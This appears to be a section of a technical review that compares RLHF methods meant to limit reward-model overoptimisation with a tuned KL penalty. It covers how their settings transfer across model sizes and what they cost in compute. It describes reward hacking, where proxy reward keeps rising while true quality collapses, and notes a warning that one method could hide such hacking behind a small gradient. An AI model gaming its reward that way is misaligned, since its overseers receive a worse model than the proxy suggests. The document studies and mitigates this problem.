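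*SuperHF* makes the broadest claim of robustness. Its method samples a batch of responses, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest and fine-tunes on it with a KL penalty. Across sweeps of about 100 runs, 37% of the ordinary RLHF runs, which used PPO, diverged and only 15.0% increased the reward, compared with 85.4% of the runs with the new method. Those shares depend on the settings tested. Including many learning rates that are too high for PPO would make it look fragile, even if practitioners know to avoid them. *SuperHF* also reports that starting from an instruction-tuned model made training easier across a wide range of KL coefficients, so developers may get some of the robustness without changing the method.

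### Whether the new settings transfer

A method that replaces the search for β with a search for another hyperparameter saves compute only if the new setting transfers. The table shows how SignCert-PO's win rate on Reddit summaries depended on q, the fraction of responses whose advantages the method reverses.

| Threshold q | Pythia, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone | 21.0% | 66.9% |
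| 0.1 | 20.3% | 66.0% |
| 0.2 | 30.1% | 65.1% |
| 0.25 | 42.8% | 64.1% |
| 0.3 | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| 0.4 | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 53.4% | 53.6% |

The best threshold q was 0.4 for Pythia and 0.1 for Qwen. Reusing Pythia's threshold on Qwen would lose 6 points compared with Qwen's best, and would do worse than using no threshold at all. Reusing Qwen's threshold on Pythia would lose 40 points, about 90% of the gain from training. In principle q should transfer better than β, because rescaling the scores rescales Δ and ε together and leaves the method unchanged. But the best q also depends on how often the reward model is wrong, which differed between Pythia and Qwen.

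The best threshold also changed with the amount of training data for the reward model. For Pythia, it was 0.4 with one pair of summaries per post, 0.3 with five, 0.4 with ten and 0.2 with twenty. With twenty pairs, every threshold did worse than the KL penalty alone, which reached 64.1%, probably because the reward model had overfitted. Only the one-pair results come from more than one run.

The best γ for gradient regularisation also changed between setups, rising 30-fold from 0.001 for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on summaries to 0.03 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AlpacaFarm. Between the same two setups, the best β rose from between 0.03 and 0.08 to 0.1, a factor of about three at most. The flatter curve for γ may therefore not reduce the loss from transferring a setting. Ackermann and colleagues report that they had to tune γ in their RLHF experiments just as they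 had to tune β. They also used a higher learning rate for gradient regularisation than for the KL penalty. Only the small step used to estimate the correction stayed the same throughout.

In theory, γ should change with the reward scale. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies J by c but the squared gradient by c², so γ has to fall by a factor of c to keep the two in balance, whereas β has to rise by a factor of c. γ may also depend on policy size because, unlike KL divergence, the gradient has one component for every weight, and a larger policy has more weights. Nobody has published a rule for adjusting γ to the width of a network.

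The results for the 3-billion-parameter policy are more encouraging. Ackermann and colleagues list only one γ for it, 0.003, and still beat the better of two KL coefficients by 6.4 points. That γ is a tenth of the best value at 1.5 billion parameters, and they don't explain how they chose it. If they guessed, the method tolerates a rough guess, but they may have relied on earlier runs, which would amount to another search.

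Resets keep β as a setting and add another, the number of steps between resets. By the formula for the optimal policy, each converged round of training between resets multiplies the probability of a response by exp(r/β). After k rounds the factor is exp(kr/β), the same as for one round with a coefficient of β/k. Five rounds with a β of 0.3 are therefore equivalent to one round with a β of 0.06. A developer who keeps β the same but trains for twice as many rounds halves the effective penalty.

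Even the ranking of methods may not transfer. Ono and colleagues also tested the behaviour-supported method, which keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, it scored 78.3% on summaries, the best of any method, against 66.9% for the KL penalty alone. With the 3-billion-parameter policy, it fell to 63.1%, while the KL penalty alone reached 89.9%. The larger test used a different gold model and only one run of the behaviour-supported method, which they had to reimplement. Still, a developer who chose this method based on the smaller policy could have lost far more performance than by reusing an old β.

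The next table shows how thoroughly each study searched β for its KL baseline, and how large its policies were.

| Method | Values of β tried for the KL baseline | New settings | Largest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignCert-PO | Six up to 1.5 billion parameters, no sweep above | Threshold q, in addition to β | 6.9 billion |
| Gradient regularisation | Five up to 1.5 billion, two at 3 billion | γ and the step size, in place of β | 3 billion |
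| Reference resets | Six at 1 billion, four at 2.8 billion | Steps between resets, in addition to β | 3 billion |
| Ensemble, as tested by Ono and colleagues | Same as for SignCert-PO | Number of reward models, penalty on disagreement | 3 billion |
| *SuperHF* | A wide range at 7 billion | Number of responses sampled and kept | 7 billion |

Ono and colleagues swept q but not β for the larger policies in the SignCert-PO experiments, because they lacked the compute. A tuned baseline matters most to the argument at these sizes. SignCert-PO's advantage also shrank as the Pythia policies grew, from 39 points at 1 billion parameters to 8 at 2.8 billion and 2 at 6.9 billion, where the KL penalty alone reached 87.3%. Policy size may not be the cause, because the gold and reward models also changed between these comparisons and the last one has only one run per method. But if the KL penalty does nearly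 as well on large policies without a sweep, a less sensitive method would save little compute.

### When a new method saves compute

Extra compute per run seldom prevents a mitigation from saving compute overall. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO training, generating responses took more than 95% of the time, so doubling the time spent on everything else would add less than 5%. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, gradient regularisation raised the time for an update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so each step became only about 1% longer. SignCert-PO changed the time per step by 1% or less. The behaviour-supported method added 25 to 32%, and AdvPO, which optimises against a pessimistic estimate of the reward, added 45 to 53%.

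Ensembles require extra compute before PPO starts. Ivison and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter reward model took about 10 hours to train, so an ensemble of three would need another 20 hours, or 28% of the length of a three-day PPO run. The developer trains each ensemble only once, however many policies they train against it.

Let h be the overhead of a new method as a fraction of an ordinary run, m the number of full-size runs it needs, and n the number that the developer would otherwise spend on tuning the KL penalty. The new method saves compute only if

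$$m(1+h)<n$$

Ivison and colleagues took three days to run PPO on a 256-size TPU pod, using a policy and a reward model with 13 billion parameters each. They tried four KL coefficients in their pilot experiments. If each coefficient took a three-day run, the alternatives would compare as follows.

| Plan | Full-size runs | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep over four values of β | 4 | 12 |
| New method with 50% overhead, settings transfer | 1 | 4.5 |
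| New method with 50% overhead, three settings to try | 3 | 13.5 |
| New method with 1% overhead, six settings to try | 6 | 18.2 |
| KL penalty with a transferred β | 1 | 3 |
| One weakly penalised run, continued to twice the best KL divergence | 1.4 | 4.2 |

A new method that needs only one run could take almost four times as long per run as a four-run sweep of β and still save compute. A method with almost no overhead would use more compute than that sweep if it needed six runs. If β transfers well enough to reuse, the KL penalty needs only one run, and any overhead makes the new method use more compute. The saving therefore depends much more on which settings transfer than on the method's overhead per run.

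The ratios are the same for larger policies, but the amounts of compute are larger. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that each PPO iteration took about 330 seconds on average for the 70-billion-parameter model and that each run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, or 18 to 37 hours. Testing four coefficients would take 73 to 147 hours, while one run with 50% overhead would take 28 to 55. Runs have since become longer, at least for reasoning. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps.

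Small runs use far less compute than large ones. *A Long Way to Go* reports 32 GPU-hours for a PPO run, and the 2,000 steps that Ono and colleagues used for their 1-billion-parameter policy take about 34 GPU-hours. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 7,700 GPU-hours for 6.7 billion parameters in 2020, on older hardware. A developer can therefore search extensively at small scale for either method, so the important difference is which method's result still holds on the large policy.

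Gradient regularisation did meet the rule in one set of experiments. Ackermann and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy from three different starting points. The time until early stopping averaged 16 minutes with gradient regularisation and 30 with the KL penalty, so h was about −0.5. They searched three values of γ and five of β, which would take 48 and 151 minutes respectively at these average times. Searching only three values of β would still have taken 91 minutes. This saving comes from faster training, so it isn't evidence about whether γ would transfer to a larger policy.

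A developer who picked settings at random from the *SuperHF* sweeps would need an average of 6.7 ordinary runs to find one that raised the reward, but 1.2 runs with the new method. By the same rule, the new method could take five times as long per run and still save compute. But developers rarely start from random settings, and a run with exploding loss wastes little compute if they stop it early. *SuperHF* acknowledges that fine-tuning takes longer with its method, and argues that compute is often not the bottleneck in learning from human preferences. If so, saving compute is not a strong reason to adopt the method.

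In *Tulu 3* (2024), a PPO run took about 28 hours on two nodes and a DPO run about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much compute. Average scores were similar without much tuning, and the developers did most of their preference tuning with DPO because experiments took less compute, though they say more tuning might have improved PPO. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO across five datasets, so a developer has to weigh the compute DPO saves in tuning against a slightly lower score.

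A mitigation can also save compute without reducing tuning. A policy trained with gradient regularisation for 84 minutes against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge matched one trained without it for 88 minutes against a 4-billion-parameter judge. With reference resets, a 1-billion-parameter policy had a higher win rate (78.1%) than a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with the ordinary penalty (68.5%), and the smaller policy also takes less compute to run after training. However, the resets needed many more gradient steps, and Ackermann and colleagues found that intervals of 400 steps took too much compute to be practical.

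### When nobody can measure gold reward

Supporters of these methods can argue that robustness is worth having even if it saves no compute, because a sweep helps only if the developer can tell which run was best. The developer can't judge this from proxy reward, and a poor substitute for gold reward can be just as misleading. In Ivison and colleagues' sweep, low KL coefficients improved AlpacaEval 2 scores but harmed maths accuracy. A bad β may then go unnoticed until people use the model.

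In SignCert-PO's main experiment, the 1-billion-parameter policy trained with the KL penalty alone fell from 55.8% at its best checkpoint to 21.0% at the end, while proxy reward kept rising. With SignCert-PO, it fell only from 62.1% to 60.0%. A developer who could see only proxy reward and trained to the end would have ended up with a much better policy using SignCert-PO.

But Ono and colleagues used the gold reward model to choose q, which this developer couldn't do. If the developer picked one of the six thresholds at random, they would get an average of 42.7% with the Pythia policy, twice the result of the KL penalty alone. With the Qwen policy they would get 62.1%, about 5 points less than the penalty alone. Without gold reward to guide the choice of q, SignCert-PO therefore helps a lot when the reward model is poor and does somewhat worse than the penalty alone when it is good. Even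 these averages assume a β chosen with the help of gold reward.

Ackermann and colleagues' maths experiments are a better test, because they reused both β and γ from earlier work without tuning. A language model judged the answers, and accuracy on the test problems was the gold measure. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5% accuracy and fell to 1.9% without regularisation, but rose to 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. At this size, the untuned KL penalty gave most of the protection that gradient regularisation did. It helped a 0.5-billion-parameter policy much less, which reached 20.7% without regularisation, 24.2% with the KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularisation.

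Gradient regularisation steers the policy towards flat regions of the reward, but a reward model can be wrong in those regions too. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could then cause reward hacking, and that a small gradient would give false reassurance. They did not see this in their experiments.

In many applications a developer can measure gold reward well enough to detect a large drop. If people compare 100 responses from a policy with reference answers, the standard error of the win rate is at most 5 points, so a fall from 56% to 21% would be obvious. Small differences take many more comparisons to detect. Confirming SignCert-PO's 2-point advantage at 6.9 billion parameters would take about 3,000 for each policy.

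Robustness therefore matters most when people can't judge the responses reliably, for example when a program is too long to review. Nobody could then use gold reward to tune β, γ or q for that task, and the best method would be one that works with settings carried over from elsewhere. Of the experiments on these methods, only those maths runs compare untuned settings directly, and their largest policy had 1.5 billion parameters.
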